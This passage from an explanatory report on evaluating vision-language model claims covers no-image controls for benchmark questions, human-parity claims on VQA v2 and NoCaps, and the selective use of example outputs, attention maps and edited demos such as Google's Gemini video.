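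The comparison was uneven because the text-only model had been trained on the benchmark's own questions, while the others were general-purpose models. The result is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at medicine, but it shows that a system can rank first on ReXVQA without using the X-rays. If a team fine-tunes a vision-language model on the ReXVQA training set and claims a record, readers need to know how well the same training works with the X-rays removed.

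#### Removing the picture silently or asking for a guess

Many benchmark builders look for questions that don't need the picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the picture without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model was less accurate on all three when asked to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the guessing prompt in 23, higher with it in 5, and the same in 2.

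The researchers think that the guessing prompt makes a model reason cautiously from the text, whereas a model that answers as if it had the picture also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is a conjecture, since they did not examine the model's internal workings. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

A benchmark builder who relies on asking models to guess without the picture will probably miss some questions that can be answered that way. MMMU-Pro had already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the remaining ones correctly when it wasn't told that the images had been removed. With four options per question, random guessing would get 25%.

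### How much of the score comes from the text

The figure of 70 to 80% compares accuracy without pictures to accuracy with them, and chance inflates this ratio. The VQA-RAD questions in the study all have yes/no answers. A model that scored 75% with the scans and 50% without them would have a ratio of 67%, although 50% is what coin tosses would achieve. A rough correction subtracts the chance level from both scores:

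ratio above chance = (accuracy without pictures − chance) / (accuracy with pictures − chance).

Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to apply this to three models on three benchmarks. Chance accuracy is 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two, which have five options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63% | 45% |
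| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |

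The average ratio falls from 63% to 47% after the correction. The text still accounts for a large part of these models' scores, but less than the uncorrected figure indicates.

The table also conflicts with the study's claim that every model scored more points without pictures than the pictures added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without pictures, and the pictures added 36.7 points. Pictures also added more than the model scored without them on MedXpertQA-MM, though by a narrower margin. These figures may come from a separate run with a different prompt, since Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score without pictures. They suspect that models have learned the benchmarks' patterns in training, partly through contamination.

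A model that answers a question correctly without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. For example, without a picture, it may answer "red" to "What is the color of the fire hydrant?" because most hydrants in its training data were red, but answer "yellow" when shown a yellow one. To test whether a model uses the picture, researchers have to change the picture so that the answer changes, as with the pairs in VQA v2.

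Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined the model's internal activity instead. They agree that an answer alone cannot show whether the model used the picture, so they labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture. For comparison, they used cases where the model had responded that the picture was needed. On pairs of reworded questions about the same image, a simple classifier predicted the label from activity in the middle of the network with 57 to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

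They suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. If so, removing guessable questions would address only the first cause. However, the "mirage-like" label is a weak point, because it would still apply to a model that used the picture properly if the picture confirmed its guess.

### The B-Clean filter

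Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a fixed group of models. It has three main steps:

1. Ask every model every question without the pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models, with pictures, on the questions that remain.

They applied it to the three benchmarks in the table above. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions from each:

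| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Chance alone would produce many of those removals. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75³) and 49% of five-option questions. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if every question needed the picture. With ten models guessing, it would remove 94% of four-option questions. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a high removal rate does not prove a benchmark is bad.

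Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but second and third place swapped on two of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points (about five questions) on the filtered MMMU-Pro and trails it by 2.0 points (about ten questions) on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM. Each of these scores has a standard error of more than two points, so neither new order is reliable. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro, and the loss of that lead on the filtered version is harder to attribute to chance.

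The lower scores are also difficult to interpret. The filter kept only questions that every model got wrong without the picture, so a model that ignored the picture and repeated its earlier answer would score zero. The filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong. On MicroVQA, the filtered scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models may get little information from the microscope images, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard or faulty.

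The set of remaining questions depends on which models take part. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) applied the same rule to five models and 4,751 questions and flagged 46.1% of the questions. Leaving out one model reduced this to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on the model. A score on a B-Clean set is therefore meaningful only within the comparison that produced it. A company claiming a record on such a set would have to filter the benchmark again and retest every model whenever a new rival appeared.

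### Audits that allow for lucky guesses

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used a less drastic filter on 18 benchmarks with 23,250 questions in total. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without the picture. On average they were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

Yuan and colleagues removed a question only if the average accuracy over all five models exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, so one lucky guess could not remove a question. The rule removed 40.7% of the questions, a much smaller share than B-Clean removed from its three benchmarks.

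They then removed questions that nearly every model got right with the picture, and questions with faulty answers or scoring. The final set of 7,262 questions ranked 27 models almost exactly as the full collection had, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Questions that don't need the picture apparently did little to distort the overall order. But the 27 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and the correlation would stay high even if a few neighbours had swapped places. Such swaps could still affect a record claim, which usually concerns the top two or three models.

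Another benchmark, MMStar, consists of questions chosen so that the picture would be essential. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on it with and without the pictures. On 303 of the 1,500 questions, or 20.2%, the models were exactly as accurate without the picture as with it. This result could easily be misreported as "a fifth of MMStar doesn't need the picture".

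The researchers checked how many such ties would occur by chance. They kept the results with pictures fixed and shuffled the results without pictures among the questions, using the same shuffle for all three models. Over 999 shuffles, an average of 17.0% of the questions had ties. The real data had only 3.2 percentage points more, although no shuffle produced as many ties. The excess was largest in science and mathematics, where knowledge can sometimes replace the picture.

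Most of the ties were wrong answers rather than successful guesses. All three models were wrong both with and without the picture on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three answered correctly without it on only 26.

### Tests that pass the control

If a model's score falls sharply without the picture, the model needs something from the picture, though perhaps not much. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied this on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The seven open models they tested scored 94 to 98% with the pictures and 50 to 57% without them, so POPE passes the no-image control.

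Lan and colleagues then removed only part of the visual information. A vision-language model turns a picture into a list of tokens, each of which mostly represents one small area. When they discarded a random 75% of the tokens, the accuracy of two models fell by only about three points. The drop was small partly because each token also carries some information about other areas. But blacking out 75% of the picture itself still left accuracy at 76 to 81%.

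A more specific test used an image generator to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one. The correct answer was then always "no", yet the six models tested still answered "yes" 27 to 63% of the time. The rest of the scene often seems enough to produce the expected answer. POPE scores therefore depend on the picture, but a high score doesn't show that the model based its answers on the object itself.

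Researchers can write questions that are very hard to guess without the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 pictures and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six open models scored 40 to 69% on the original questions with the pictures, and 5 to 9% without them. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each picture, each revealing less about the original question than the one before. On these, the models scored 1 to 9% without the pictures.

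Benchmark designers can therefore avoid this fault, but rewriting the questions probably made little difference here, since the originals were almost as hard to guess. The answer format seems a better explanation. A separate model checked whether each answer matched the official one, and a question that calls for a particular number or name is much harder to guess than one with "yes" and "no" or four options. Some models may also have declined to answer without a picture, which would lower their scores without making the questions any harder to guess.

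The control also covered only fairly small open models because of cost, and larger ones might guess better. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the official answers to the questions that Gemini wrote from the picture alone, so a benchmark builder who uses this method to make questions harder to guess has to budget for careful checking.

### Reporting a no-image control beside a record

A team claiming a record should run the control on its own system and on the closest rival, with the same prompts and settings as in the main test. It should report both scores for each system, along with the chance level and margins of error. If the team trained on the benchmark's training set, it should also train a version without pictures, because the ReXVQA result shows how much a model can learn from the questions alone. These checks take little effort compared with developing the system. Degtiarev and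 colleagues have added a text-only run and the shuffling test to VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation program.

Refusals need to be counted separately, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score without pictures even if it could have guessed well. Without pictures, 67.5% of GPT-5-nano's answers on MMStar contained no readable choice, compared with 1.1% for another of the models tested. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 78.9% of cases. Teams can reduce this problem by running the test without pictures twice, once without telling the model that the picture was removed and once with an instruction to guess. The higher score is the better estimate of how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

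Other controls can reveal shortcuts that this one misses. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, also tests models with the picture and answer options but no question. A model that does well without the question may be picking the option that best fits the picture, or the one that looks most like a correct answer. Swapping the picture for one that changes the correct answer, as in VQA v2, directly tests whether the model uses the picture.

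For a record claim, the most useful comparison is between the two systems' gains from the picture:

lead with pictures = lead without pictures + difference in the gain from pictures.

If a new system leads by three points both with and without the pictures, its advantage probably comes from better knowledge or better guessing. Testing without the pictures can also strengthen a claim. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.0 points with the pictures but trailed it by 5.0 without them. The pictures added 36.4 points to the newer model's score and 18.4 to the older one's. Unless the newer model refused more often when the pictures were missing, its lead came from using them better.

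## Claims that a system matches or beats people

Some announcements compare a system with people instead of with earlier systems. This comparison is fair only if the people and the system did the same task under the same rules. The human score also depends on the methods used to collect and calculate it, which announcements rarely describe.

### One more caption for each COCO picture

To get a human score for COCO, Chen and colleagues collected one more caption for each test image and scored it on the evaluation server as if a system had written it. The captions scored 0.854 on CIDEr-D with five references and 0.910 with forty, or 85.4 and 91.0 on the scale that papers use. Chen and colleagues accurately headed the table "Human Agreement", since the scores measure how closely one worker's wording matches that of other workers who described the same picture.

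Systems passed these figures in the benchmark's first year. Even the program by Devlin and colleagues that only copied training captions scored slightly higher than people, with either five or forty reference captions per image. Newer systems are much further ahead on CIDEr, yet the THUMB raters still preferred human captions. A CIDEr score above the human one is therefore poor evidence that a system describes pictures as well as people do.

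### One person's answer against nine others

The human score on VQA also measures agreement among workers. The organisers compare each worker's answer with the other nine answers, give a third of a mark for each match up to one full mark, and average the results. Agrawal and colleagues report a score of 83.30 for the first VQA dataset under the heading "Inter-human Agreement".

The published human score for VQA v2, 80.83, very probably comes from the same procedure. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI trends, refers readers to that section of the VQA paper for an explanation of human accuracy in the VQA v2 challenge.

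People can score low on VQA questions that they find easy. In the first dataset, people scored 96.43 on questions starting "Is there", 43.56 on those starting "Where" and 21.50 on those starting "Why". People can usually say why someone is holding an umbrella, but they give different reasons or word the same reason differently, and the scoring program requires an exact match. Researchers had noticed this on DAQUAR, an earlier question-answering dataset with a human score of 50.20%, and *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) collected several answers to each question to study how far people agreed.

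The procedure puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose ten people answer "What is the man doing?" as follows:

| Answer | People who gave it | Matches among the other nine | Score for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| resting | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| sitting | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| waiting, reading, thinking, relaxing | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

Each person answers without knowing what the others wrote, and the average person scores (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/3 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.47. A system that answers "resting" scores 1, because four people gave that answer. The system only has to predict the most common answer, which its training data help it do, so it may not interpret the picture any better than the people do.

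The disadvantage is small on yes/no questions. If eight people say "yes" and two say "no", the average person scores 0.87, and every other split gives a higher average. If they split six to four, everyone gets full marks, and so does a system that gives either answer. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) criticises the scoring rule for giving opposite answers the highest score. On questions with many possible answers, the average person can lose half the marks or more.

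Agrawal and colleagues also had three people answer each of 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the first dataset. The average person scored 88.53, while the majority answer scored 91.54, so combining the same people's answers by vote added three points. The question format made a larger difference, since the human score on the same questions was 80.62 when they were open-ended.

### Alibaba's claim on VQA v2

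In 2021, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba announced that their system was the first to reach human parity on the VQA leaderboard. The test-standard scores were:

| Type of question | People | Alibaba's system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 95.48 | 93.55 | −1.93 |
| Number | 81.29 | 72.01 | −9.28 |
| Other | 67.97 | 72.67 | +4.70 |
| All | 80.83 | 81.26 | +0.43 |

The overall lead is probably too large to be due to the choice of test questions, since the margin of error on this split is about a quarter of a point. But the system scored below people on two of the three types of question. It came out ahead overall because about half of the questions are of the "other" type, where people's answers vary most and the scoring rule lowers their scores the most. Five earlier systems in the same leaderboard table had already beaten the human score on that type.

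If voting added three points to the VQA v2 human score, as it did on the multiple-choice questions, a small panel of people would score about 84 and easily beat Alibaba's system. This is only a rough estimate, because the multiple-choice questions had a different format and came from a different dataset.

The system's main component combined the votes of 46 models, and two others specialised in reading text and telling the time. Another network chose which component should answer each question. On test-dev, the 46 models alone scored 80.05. Adding the text reader raised the score to 81.00, and then adding the clock reader raised it to 81.27. The best single model that Yan and colleagues list scored 77.61 on test-standard, more than three points below the human score.

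Yan and colleagues credit the result to better visual features, a better way of combining words and pictures, and the specialised components. They also examined 1,000 validation questions to see where the system did better or worse than people. Some questions belong to more than one category:

| What the question requires | Questions | People | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense knowledge | 767 | 80.04 | 83.60 |
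| Relations between objects | 159 | 70.20 | 71.19 |
| Counting | 103 | 81.29 | 77.76 |
| Reading text | 74 | 76.62 | 52.03 |
| Specialised recognition | 70 | 59.76 | 68.14 |
| Reading a clock | 7 | 60.66 | 86.00 |
| Ambiguous or unanswerable | 5 | 49.52 | 70.00 |

They attribute the system's lead in specialised recognition to its training, which lets it memorise things an ordinary worker may not know, such as bird species and motorcycle brands. This is plausible, and people do make mistakes. The system correctly read one clock as 8:05, for example, while some workers confused the hands and answered 1:40. But the claim that it reads clocks better than people is based on seven questions.

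The scoring rule could also produce leads like these, and Yan and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. The last row suggests that the rule matters. If the picture doesn't contain the answer, a system can't score well by seeing more than people do, though it can still predict what they wrote. This evidence is weak because there are only five such questions. A better test would compare the system's answers with the most common human answer, or ask people to judge which answers are correct.

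In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), people judged whether models' answers were correct. Models fine-tuned on VQA v2 did worse on that dataset under human judgement than under the automatic score. The researchers found errors in some of the official answers, so part of a model's score can come from repeating those errors.

Yan and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions, acknowledging that the system is weak at counting many small objects and at questions that require both reading text and understanding the scene. It also works only in a "closed-set scenario". Its main component chooses from a list of 3,129 answers, which suits VQA v2 but not a user whose question needs an answer outside that list.

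Later systems beat the human score by a wider margin. HyperAI's aggregator page *Visual Question Answering On Vqa V2 Test Std* lists one at 84.03. The human score is not an upper limit, because a system that always gave the most common answer to each question would score well above the average person. In 2021, as systems approached the human score, Sheng, Singh and colleagues warned in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* that the task was still far from solved.

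### Microsoft's claim on unfamiliar objects

A year before Alibaba's announcement, Microsoft made a similar claim about captioning on the NoCaps benchmark. The benchmark, described in *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018), has 15,100 pictures containing nearly 400 kinds of object that COCO captions rarely or never mention. Systems may learn captioning only from COCO, but they may learn to recognise the other objects from labelled pictures.

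Workers wrote eleven captions for each picture. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues drew one at random to represent human performance and kept the other ten as references. The workers saw a list of verified labels for objects in the picture. In a pilot without the list, someone had described a red panda as "a brown rodent". Systems are not allowed to use these labels on the test pictures, so in this respect the comparison favoured people.

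Microsoft's system, VIVO, first learned to match labels such as "accordion" to parts of pictures, using 1.7 million labelled images, and then learned to write captions from COCO. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020) state in *VIVO* that their best version had a higher CIDEr score than people on the nocaps dataset as a whole. They had also trained the system to raise its CIDEr score, using the self-critical method of Rennie and colleagues. The people who wrote the human captions had no such training and were not trying to match anyone else's wording.

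Microsoft's blog post *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks* states in its introduction that the system "surpasses human performance for the first time". Its results section limits the claim to CIDEr, a single automatic score, but the headline doesn't mention this limit. The post also gives the paper's title with the words "Surpassing Human Performance", which are missing from the version with a 2021 conference copyright.

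The announcement claims a win over people only on CIDEr, one of the two main metrics for NoCaps, and not on the other, SPICE. NoCaps also has separate results for pictures with only familiar objects, only new ones, and both. A higher CIDEr score on the whole dataset doesn't show that the system beat people on pictures with only new objects, which most directly test the ability to describe such objects.

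VIVO's result closed a gap between systems and people in automatic scores. When NoCaps appeared, Agrawal, Desai and colleagues believed it was the only captioning benchmark on which people still outscored the best systems under automatic scoring. But systems had outscored people on COCO for years without writing better captions. To show that VIVO described new objects better than people did, Microsoft would have needed people to compare the captions with the pictures.

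### Four human scores for the same questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of different wording, but the human score still depends on how people view the picture. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 papers that introduced visual question answering benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

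The researchers then tested people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. They reduced every question to two options, so that guessing would score 50%. The participants were English-speaking adults, not specialists. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it, or for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the picture or only afterwards. The results for the 100 online participants were:

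| Time with the picture | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before the picture | 68.7% |
| no limit | after the picture | 75.8% |
| no limit | before the picture | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the lowest human score but only six beat the highest. Whether the seven in between were "better than people" depended on which human score they were compared with, a detail that most benchmark papers leave out.

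The strongest model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, well above people under any of the four conditions. The result is good evidence that the model outperforms ordinary adults on this version of the test, but part of its lead comes from showing participants pictures between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide that they could not zoom in on. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people scored 60.6% under the best condition, although the published human score is 98.95%.

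The two V\* figures are not strictly comparable, because the published one covers the full benchmark in its original format. If people had reached the published figure here, their average over the ten benchmarks would have risen from 81.0% to about 84.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would still have led by almost nine points. Zooming might also have helped people on two other benchmarks with fine detail, so the true lead could be smaller. Across the eleven strongest models that generate text, V\* and those two benchmarks accounted for 76% of the questions that a model answered correctly and most people got wrong.

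Human accuracy also depends on the number of options. It fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers restored the original two to five options on 192 of the questions. Comparing a model's score on two-option questions with people's score on the original ones would give the model a large advantage.

### What a sound comparison requires

*HumanVQA* recommends showing people the question first and letting them look at the picture for as long as they like, since this is closest to how researchers test models. People and models should get the same questions, options and scoring. When the answer depends on small details, people should be able to zoom in, or the report should state that the screen limited their score. For a fair comparison, people should also have any other tools the model has, such as cropping or web search.

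The people in the comparison must also match the claim. Mechanical Turk workers can stand in for ordinary adults, but a claim of "expert-level" performance needs specialists in the relevant field, with enough time and their usual equipment. The comparison should include enough specialists to show how much they differ, because a system may beat the average expert and still do worse than a good one. A test that can be passed without the picture is still flawed when experts take it. For example, a text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions.

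A fair comparison compares one model with one person, or an ensemble of models with a panel of people. *CARETS* (2022), which introduces tests for visual question answering systems, describes one way to build a panel. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. If there was no majority, or most workers called the question ambiguous, the panel got no credit. This rule probably makes the reported human score too low on unclear questions.

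If answers or captions can be worded in many ways, people should judge them without knowing which came from a machine. Such a study can be small. In *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022), 24 people gave captions for 60 NoCaps pictures separate ratings for correctness, detail and fluency, with human and machine captions in random order. A study of this size can detect a large difference but could not confirm a lead as narrow as Alibaba's.

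A team that has to use an automatic score should explain the scoring rule to the human participants and let them practise on training examples. The system has had that advantage, and without it people may lose marks for correct answers in an unusual form. The team should also publish results for each type of question, with margins of error that account for which questions and people were chosen. In Alibaba's case, such a breakdown showed that the system trailed people by nine points on number questions, although it led by less than half a point overall.

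## Example captions and answers shown in papers and demonstrations

Claims of state-of-the-art results often come with example outputs. A typical figure shows a photograph, the system's caption or answer, and sometimes a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that the system used. Each of these qualitative examples is a single output that readers judge by eye.

An example is good evidence that a system can produce a particular output. One caption is enough to explain the task or show what a certain kind of error looks like, and one wrong answer refutes a claim that a system never makes that mistake. An example can also illustrate a mechanism, such as how a network shifts between regions of an image as it writes a caption. But readers can't infer how often the system succeeds unless they know how the authors chose the example.

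### The arithmetic of selection

If a captioning system is right on 60% of 5,000 test images, its makers can choose from about 3,000 successes to fill an eight-picture figure. If it is right on only 5%, they still have 250 to choose from. A figure of hand-picked successes therefore does not help readers tell a good system from a bad one.

Eight pictures drawn at random would be much more informative than eight hand-picked ones. A system that is right 60% of the time has a 1.7% chance of getting all eight right (0.6⁸), while one that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸), about 26 times as high.

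Examples comparing two systems can also be chosen to favor one of them. If each system is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, each succeeds where the other fails on 24% of the images (0.6 × 0.4), or about 1,200 in a test set of 5,000. Hard images tend to be hard for both systems, which lowers that number, but either team could still fill a figure with images on which only its own system is right.

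### Example figures in record-setting papers

The conference version of the 2018 attention paper shows one caption, "Two men playing frisbee in a dark field", and one answer, "kitchen", both of which are successes. Anderson and colleagues do not explain how they chose these examples, and they show no other system's output for either picture.

A longer version of the paper has a supplement that includes failures. In one, the system described a jumping dog as lying in the grass. In others, it failed at reading or counting, for example when asked for the number on a bus. The supplement also compares the system with the team's own grid baseline on a picture of a bathroom with a couch but no toilet. The baseline's caption mentioned a toilet, while the new system's correctly mentioned the couch. Anderson and colleagues say the picture is unusual and use it to illustrate the error of guessing an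 object from its usual surroundings. This is a fair use of an example, but one picture can't show how often the new system avoids the error.

In *Unified Vision-Language Pre-Training for Image Captioning and VQA*, Zhou, Palangi and colleagues (2020) claimed records on both tasks for Unified-VLP, one of the systems in the THUMB ratings. Their figure shows four pictures, two labelled as failures, each with the human captions, a question, and the outputs of three versions of their system. They don't say how they chose the pictures, and they show no outputs from other teams' systems.

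The figure also gives each caption's CIDEr score, so readers can compare these four pictures with the whole validation set. The two versions below differ in whether the network was pretrained on pictures paired with text:

| Measure | Four pictures, with pretraining | Four pictures, without | Whole set, with | Whole set, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 94.0 | 57.6 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| VQA accuracy | 50 | 0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |

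The figure includes failures, so it does not overstate how well the full system performs. But it greatly exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, which is 36.4 CIDEr points on these pictures and 4.1 on the whole set.

Even the labels "success" and "failure" are open to question. One caption labelled a success describes people under umbrellas "in the rain", although a human caption printed beside it describes them as "in the sun". In an example labelled a failure, the system counted two people where the official answer was one. Zhou, Palangi and colleagues argue that the system was right, because there is also a person inside the gondola.

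An earlier paper, *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), grouped its example captions by human rating, so its figure includes bad captions as well as good ones. Two workers rated each caption from 1 (unrelated to the picture) to 4 (no errors), and a separate chart shows the distribution of ratings. The system's captions averaged 2.72 on 1,000 COCO images and 2.37 on another dataset, Flickr8k, where human captions averaged 3.89. The team also put the system's outputs online. They still chose which captions to print in each group, but readers can check how typical a flawless one is.

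In a follow-up, *Show and Tell* (2016), the same team drew 20 images at random and printed the most interesting-looking ones with captions from their old and new systems. They report that the new caption was better in all but one case. Although they were judging their own work, this is fairly strong evidence of improvement if it refers to all 20 images, and much weaker evidence if it refers only to the printed ones.

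Drawing images at random does little to prevent cherry-picking if the examples are then chosen from that sample by hand. A system that is right 60% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least eight of 20 random images right, enough to fill an eight-picture figure with successes.

### Attention maps

The coloured overlays usually show how much attention weight the network gave each part of the picture. In the "kitchen" example, the 2018 system gave the most weight to a stovetop. Readers may take such an overlay as proof that the system used the right part of the picture and that its answer can be trusted.

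Until 2016, researchers had judged the attention maps in captioning papers only by looking at a few examples. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (2016), Liu, Mao and colleagues measured how much of the attention weight fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects named in a caption. When a standard network had to produce captions written by people, 38% of the weight fell inside the boxes, compared with 32% for weight spread evenly over the picture. For matching phrases in the network's own captions, the figures were 52% and 40%. The maps were better than chance, but much less precise than a well-chosen example suggests.

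Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, compared models' attention maps with human ones. They gave people a blurred picture with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts needed to answer the question. Other people then scored 78.7% using the partly sharpened pictures and 80.0% using the originals, so the human maps had captured most of what people needed to answer the questions.

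The best model's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between different people's maps. A program that predicts where people look from the picture alone, without the question, reached 0.50, largely because both it and people tend to favour the centre of the picture. When Das and colleagues left out human maps that favoured the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the model's to 0.11. A model may answer correctly using different clues from a person, so low agreement does not prove that its evidence was bad.

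In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a neat attention map goes with a correct answer, and found almost no relationship in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation between the spread of attention and the correctness of the answer was −0.01. Attention still mattered to the computation, since hiding the 30% of the picture with the most weight lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. The consistency of a model's answers when asked the same question ten times was a better guide to correctness, with a correlation of 0.43.

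A model can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. Anderson and colleagues noted that their system's attention maps were often well focused even when its answers were wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that a newer model attended to the relevant details of three-legged animals and altered logos but miscounted them. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention was on the right object but the text gave it the wrong attribute. These are also selected examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), a model's answers improved when the regions it had already attended to were highlighted, which suggests that models often fail to use the information they attend to.

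Some maps do pass a strict test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) compares the effect of hiding the regions that its model's map marked as important with that of hiding the same number of random regions. On V\*, the benchmark about small details in large pictures, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5% with the marked regions hidden and to 77.7% with random regions hidden. This is good evidence that the map identified regions the model needed. The drop would probably be smaller on questions about a whole scene.

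### Written reasoning and enlarged crops

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not be based on the image, even when it seems to describe what the image shows, because models also write confident reasoning when no image is provided.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a picture. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the object. If the reasoning reflects what influenced the answer, it should mention objects more often when removing them causes a large shift.

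Across eight open models, the average correlation was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the averages rose to 0.30 and 0.26. Noise may partly explain the low correlations. In a control with one model that reasoned first, passing pictures through the editor without removing anything shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average, more than half of the 0.138 shift from removing an object.

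Some models also enlarge parts of the picture as they reason, and a figure can show these crops as evidence. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the crops with ones from the wrong part of the picture and left the written steps unchanged. Accuracy on V\* fell by 1.1 points for one model and 1.6 for another, and neither drop was statistically significant. When they inserted mistakes into the written steps instead, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

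The crops may matter more than these results suggest, because the unchanged text could already have described the original crop's contents. But many crops were also inadequate, as GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 59% of cases for the first model and 41% for the second. A correct answer therefore doesn't show sound reasoning. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also found correct answers whose reasoning did not match the picture.

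### Google's Gemini video

Editing can make a product demonstration more misleading than a selected figure, because it can change the system's apparent speed and hide the instructions it received. In December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures while a voice seems to comment in real time. The YouTube description disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video using written prompts and still frames from the footage.

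The prompts also gave the model help that viewers could not see. In the video, the person silently makes three gestures and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. In Google's blog post about the demonstration, the prompt showed all three gestures together and included a hint that this was a game.

Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project and the first author of *Show and Tell*, responded that the prompts and outputs were real but shortened. He said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like and was meant to inspire developers. His response supports the claim that the model could answer those prompts, but the video depicted a system doing something harder, following live video and recognising the game without a hint. A company can avoid this confusion by showing the full prompts and real delays and stating how many attempts it made.

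### Choosing and reporting examples fairly

The simplest remedy is to draw examples at random, as Das and colleagues did for their figure comparing human and machine attention maps. Authors should state the seed so that others can repeat the draw, and choose it before they see any outputs. Otherwise they could try different seeds until they liked the result. If a system is right 60% of the time, finding a seed that gives eight correct examples out of eight would take about 60 tries on average.

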